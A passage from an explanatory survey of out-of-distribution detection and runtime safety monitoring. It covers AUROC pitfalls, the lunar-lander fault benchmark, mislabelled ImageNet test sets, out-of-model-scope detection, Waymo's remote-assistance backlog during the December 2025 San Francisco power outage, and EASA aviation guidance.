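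A fixed score also limits what any threshold can achieve. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) therefore uses the labels to update the score as well as the threshold. Whenever the expert has found enough new foreign inputs, the system trains a small network on the classifier's features to tell these from the original normal data. It keeps the new score only if that score lets the system accept clearly more normal inputs at a safe threshold. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and energy as the initial score, the system eventually accepted over 40% more normal inputs than one that adjusted only the threshold, while keeping misses below 5%.

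The new score is tailored to the foreign inputs seen so far, which puts it at a disadvantage when different ones arrive. After a switch from photographs of places to CIFAR-100 objects, the miss rate rose above its limit, at first by more than with the fixed score, then came back down as new labels arrived. Yamada and colleagues prove their guarantee only for a stricter version of the method, which estimates the miss rate from labels collected after the latest training, and only when the foreign inputs do not change. The experiments instead used all the labels and a smaller margin, and assumed that the expert is always right.

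## Judging a detector and acting on its flags

Whether a detector is good enough depends on what happens after it flags or accepts an input. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 scans a day and its staff have time to review 50 flagged ones. The false alarm rate then has to stay below about 0.5%, and the hospital has to decide what share of anomalous scans it can tolerate missing. The detector is good enough if a single threshold meets both limits on the kinds of anomaly the hospital will actually see.

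### Equal AUROC, different errors

AUROC can't show whether a detector meets such limits, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Suppose a test has 100 normal inputs and 10 foreign ones. Detector A scores eight foreign inputs above every normal input and the other two below every normal input. Detector B scores all ten foreign inputs just below the top 20 normal inputs and above the other 80. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.8, because the foreign input scores higher in 800 of the 1,000 possible pairs of a foreign and a normal input.

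| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Foreign inputs missed at 5 false alarms | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False alarms needed to catch all 10 | 100 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

If staff can handle only five false alarms, detector A is useful and detector B is not. Detector B is the only acceptable choice if they can handle 20 and any miss would be disastrous.

FPR95 also ranks the two detectors differently depending on which of its two conventions is used. Detector A does better when the false-alarm rate is fixed at 5%, and detector B does better when the detection rate is fixed at 95%.

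### A benchmark of faulty landings

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander steered by a program that had learned from rewards for its actions (reinforcement learning). They fitted the detectors to 30 clean flights, then tested them on nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine control, with 20 flights for each kind. Each fault began a third of the way into the flight, leaving 334 steps to detect it. They computed AUROC by comparing scores during the fault with scores from the same steps of a matching clean flight.

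The table shows averages over the nine faults for five of the detectors. PEDM predicts the lander's next state from its current state and the chosen action, and uses the prediction error as the score. The time-series detector summarises the last few steps with simple statistics.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate when catching 95% of faulty steps | Steps before the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
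| PEDM | 0.874 | 37.8% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 109 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 80.6% | 146 |

For eight of the nine faults, the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest false alarm rate at 95% detection. The exception was a fault that distorted the lander's movement only when the program chose the main engine. PEDM had the best AUROC (0.636) but a false alarm rate of 87.6%. The time-series detector had a lower rate, 76.4%, even though its AUROC of 0.489 was slightly below chance. With false alarm rates this high, neither detector would be much use against this fault.

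AUROC was a worse guide to how quickly a detector raised an alarm. When the fault exaggerated all of the lander's movements, PEDM had a higher AUROC than the time-series detector (0.927 versus 0.899) but took 297 steps on average to raise an alarm, compared with 27 for the time-series detector.

A short delay can also be luck, since a detector that flagged one step in 100 at random would raise its first alarm within 100 steps on average. On delayed sensor readings, the time-series detector was the fastest of the eight, at 73 steps, but its AUROC was only 0.533, so many of its alarms may have been false.

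### How test data can mislead

A detector's results depend on how severe the test anomalies are. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when Mittag and colleagues multiplied the lander's movement at each step by 1.15, and 0.927 when they multiplied it by 2.2.

A detector's AUROC also depends on which normal data is used for comparison. One detector in the benchmark measures how quickly similar flight paths diverge. Its AUROC was 0.901 when steps after the fault began were compared with earlier steps of the same flight. But its scores tend to rise late in any flight, and the same comparison of later with earlier steps gave 0.812 on clean flights. When the steps after the fault began were compared with clean steps from the same point in the flight, the AUROC was 0.539.

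With images, even the label "foreign" can be wrong. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the collections researchers commonly use as foreign data for ImageNet. They counted an image as foreign if it showed none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even in the background, and many images did not qualify.

The last column of the table gives the AUROC that a perfect detector would get. Such a detector ranks every truly foreign image above the normal ones, but it treats the mislabelled images as normal, so they rank above a normal image only half the time. If a share p of the collection is mislabelled, the AUROC is 1 − p/2.

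| Collection | Images that show an ImageNet class | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 |

Some of the overlap is between categories. Places, for example, has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet has one for hay. In other cases a familiar object happens to be in the picture, such as a zebra in a photograph chosen for its stripes.

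These errors penalise better models. In a picture of an empty desert road, a strong transformer identified a pole, which is an ImageNet class, with high confidence, so the test counted the picture as a missed foreign image. A weaker network did not identify the pole and had low confidence, which the test counted as a correct detection. On Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector apparently missed contained ImageNet objects.

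The errors also distort comparisons between scores. Removing the mislabelled images from Species reduced the miss rate by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis score and by 25.6% for maximum softmax.

SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD collections behind the OpenOOD results on ImageNet quoted earlier, so the detectors are probably better than those results suggest. The other is NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues built as a clean alternative. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image by eye.

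Even a clean test set depends on which images people chose to include, because, as Bitterwolf and colleagues point out, nobody can draw a random sample of everything a detector might encounter. They therefore added synthetic images that test for particular weaknesses, such as failing to notice a broken camera. Many detectors struggled with these supposedly easy images, especially some that did well on photographs.

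### Finding the step at fault

When a detector misses too many anomalies, the developer needs to know which of the three steps to change. After confirming that the missed inputs are anomalous, the developer can check the steps in order.

1. Does the representation separate the missed inputs from normal ones? An oracle test like Li and colleagues', with a classifier trained on examples of both, can answer this. If the classifier fails on further examples, the detector probably needs different features.
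2. Does the score rank these anomalies above normal inputs? The developer should measure this at the false alarm rates that the system can tolerate. If the classifier succeeded but the score fails, the model or the score is at fault.
3. Does the threshold deliver its promised false alarm rate on fresh normal data? If not, the developer should look for drift or for a fault in the calibration data.

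The second check needs fresh anomalies of the same kind, because the missed inputs all scored below the threshold and would make any score look worse than it is. If the score does well on this check, the first check is unnecessary, because a score can't separate inputs that have the same representation.

The third check has to allow for chance. With a target of 5%, 999 calibration inputs and 1,000 fresh normal inputs, the measured rate will usually lie between about 3% and 7% even if nothing is wrong. If the measured rate is consistent with the target and the score ranks inputs well, but the detector still misses too much, the target may be too low.

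PEDM's slow alarms in the landing benchmark, for example, come from its threshold. When the fault multiplied every movement by 2.2, PEDM's AUROC was 0.927, so its representation must contain the information needed to tell faulty steps from clean ones. The score also ranks steps fairly well, since PEDM can catch 95% of faulty steps at a false alarm rate of 17%. But Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score on held-out clean steps. Hardly any clean steps exceed it, but most faulty steps don't either, because they score higher than clean steps from the same point in a flight but lower than the most unusual clean step in the sample.

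Lowering the threshold to the point with 17% false alarms would cause a false alarm about every six steps. But the fault persists, so the detector could wait until at least eight of the last ten scores exceed the lower threshold before raising an alarm. If successive scores were independent, ten clean steps would trigger an alarm about once in 44,000 times, and ten faulty steps would do so 99% of the time. Scores from neighbouring steps are usually correlated, so the real gain would be smaller, and the developer would have to measure it on fresh clean flights.

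Delayed sensor readings cause a failure at the first check instead. The benchmark replaced each reading with one from a few steps earlier. A delayed reading is still an ordinary reading, so a detector that looks at one state at a time can't detect the delay, whatever its score or threshold. It would also need the lander's action at that moment. PEDM uses the action but still reached an AUROC of only 0.697.

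### Foreign inputs and wrong predictions

All these tests count a detector as successful if it finds foreign inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor meant to protect a system from its neural network's errors should catch wrong predictions instead. They define a model's scope as the inputs it gets right, and call the task of flagging everything else out-of-model-scope detection.

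A foreign input can lie within the scope. When Guérin and colleagues moderately brightened CIFAR-10 images, their classifier's accuracy dropped by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of the images correctly. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard mostly correct answers. An ordinary image can also lie outside the scope, because the classifier gets it wrong.

To measure the difference, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which was possible because they knew where each image came from. They used three sets of normal images and two kinds of network. For each set they chose three collections with new classes, three kinds of image damage and three adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. This made 54 test cases.

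Even with new classes, where every prediction on a foreign image is wrong, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median case, because the rest were on normal images. With damaged images and attacks, it caught an even smaller share, and many of the predictions it rejected were correct.

The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector catches depends on how common foreign inputs are. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of normal inputs wrong and every foreign input wrong. If half of all inputs are foreign, the perfect detector catches 95% of the errors. If 1% are foreign, then 10,000 inputs include 100 foreign ones and 495 misclassified normal ones, and the detector catches only 17% of the errors. In a system that rarely receives foreign inputs, most errors may therefore be ones OOD detection isn't designed to catch.

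Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the best at detecting foreign inputs were not always the best at detecting errors. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, flags an image if its features fall outside the ranges seen in training. It caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of foreign images. Computing the monitor's ranges only from training images that the classifier got right raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in the share of false alarms among its flags.

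### Correct answers outside the tested conditions

Safety engineers have a reason to care about foreign inputs even when the prediction is right. Hodge and colleagues explain that engineers make safety claims only for a system's intended conditions and can't assume the claims hold outside them. Suppose a landing system has passed its tests in daylight and then reads a runway correctly at night. Nobody knows at the time that the reading is correct, and no test has shown that the next night reading can be relied on.

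*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proposes a definition between the two positions. Whether an input is in distribution still depends on how well models perform on it, as Guérin and colleagues would have it. But correct classification must hold for the training method as a whole, not just for one exact set of parameters, which excludes inputs that a model gets right by luck.

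The disagreement matters most for untested conditions. Guérin and colleagues recommend their approach partly because developers can easily use labelled data to measure how well it works. Developers can measure how many errors a monitor catches on brightened images, but not how many it will catch in conditions that nobody foresaw. Checking that the system is still within its intended conditions does not require knowing the right answer.

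A developer can use both criteria. Where labelled data exist, it is better to test whether a monitor flags wrong predictions, and Guérin and colleagues recommend including foreign inputs in such tests. Without labelled data, the developer has no evidence that the predictions are right, so rejecting unfamiliar inputs is more cautious.

### What to do with a flag

A flag makes a system safer only if it leads to a useful response. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that most surveys of monitors concentrate on detection, but safety engineers must also identify the threats, set requirements, plan the recovery and evaluate the result.

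The right recovery depends on why the input is unusual. If a camera is noisy, software may be able to clean up the image, or the system can switch to a backup sensor. If a dog appears and the driving model has no class for dogs, neither fix will help. Ferreira and colleagues say that recovery from such novelties shouldn't depend on getting a better prediction. The car can slow down, stop or ask a person, but each response has a drawback. For example, a car that stopped for every object its sensors detected would be much less useful.

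The delay from human review depends on how many other requests are waiting. Suppose ten reviewers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. On an ordinary day a fleet sends 10 a minute, and few wait long. If a storm raises this to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take half an hour to reach a reviewer.

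An average false alarm rate is a poor measure of this risk, because the rate may be low over a year but very high on the day of the storm, when the same conditions affect every vehicle at once. The developer therefore needs to test the detector and the reviewers together on such a day, and to decide what a vehicle should do if no reviewer answers.

Reviewers can also make mistakes. In 2026, Senator Markey's office questioned seven American operators of self-driving vehicles about the remote staff who advise their vehicles. The time lag between vehicles and staff varied across companies, which suggests that each sets its own limit. Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but according to the senator's report, a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

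### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis, and knocked out many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. These requests have the same effect as a detector's flags, since in uncertain cases the car waits for a person, though Waymo does not describe the mechanism as an OOD detector and the cars already had a rule for dark lights.

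The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but they also produced what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike" in requests. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were out from about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and replies took longer than usual. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

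Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits the filing. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

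Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Stopping can be a safe response for one car but a poor one when hundreds of cars do it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car's request separately.

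Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. Waymo has not said how many were on duty during the outage.

Waymo says it has made two changes since. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, much as a drift monitor does when scores change. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives all the cars there more context and reduces requests. Neither change requires more reviewers, but both depend on somebody noticing the outage in time.

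### What safety guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published some of the most specific guidance on such monitors. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA sets out objectives for companies that seek approval for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The system should be able to:

- indicate how confident it is in its outputs
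- monitor whether its inputs are within the intended conditions, in both range and distribution
- monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits
- monitor whether its confidence stays at the specified level

The company should also record the results of this monitoring. The records serve to detect drift and to investigate accidents.

Checking distribution as well as range can catch inputs that a range check would miss. In the two-sensor example, both readings at (2, −2) are within their usual ranges, and only their combination is abnormal. Torens and Gupta (2025) list simpler conditions that a monitor might check, such as altitude, lighting, weather and whether the aircraft is inside a permitted area. An aircraft can measure some of these directly, without a learned detector.

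*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes an output monitor that looks for objects with implausible sizes or positions and for labels that flip from one moment to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) adds a check on the network's internal features, which rejects a prediction if the features the network normally uses to reach it are missing. This check could catch a confident answer based on an image that looks valid, but not an error the network makes when those features are present.

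These monitoring objectives do not set a maximum miss rate or false alarm rate, so the company has to derive these limits from its own safety assessment. EASA also wants companies to show that their data cover the intended conditions completely. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) treat showing this as a separate research problem in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*.

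The concept paper is not binding and, by its own description, is neither definitive nor detailed guidance. EASA began the formal process by publishing a proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026.

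The SOTIF standard for road vehicles covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a car meets a situation its designers did not foresee. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, found that the version current at the time had no strict criteria for robustness to out-of-distribution inputs.

Hodge and colleagues describe how a monitor can fit into a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. The developer has to show that the monitor will detect when the assumptions behind the argument no longer hold. The developer also needs a plan for each alert, covering the immediate response, an assessment of the impact and the steps to fix the cause.
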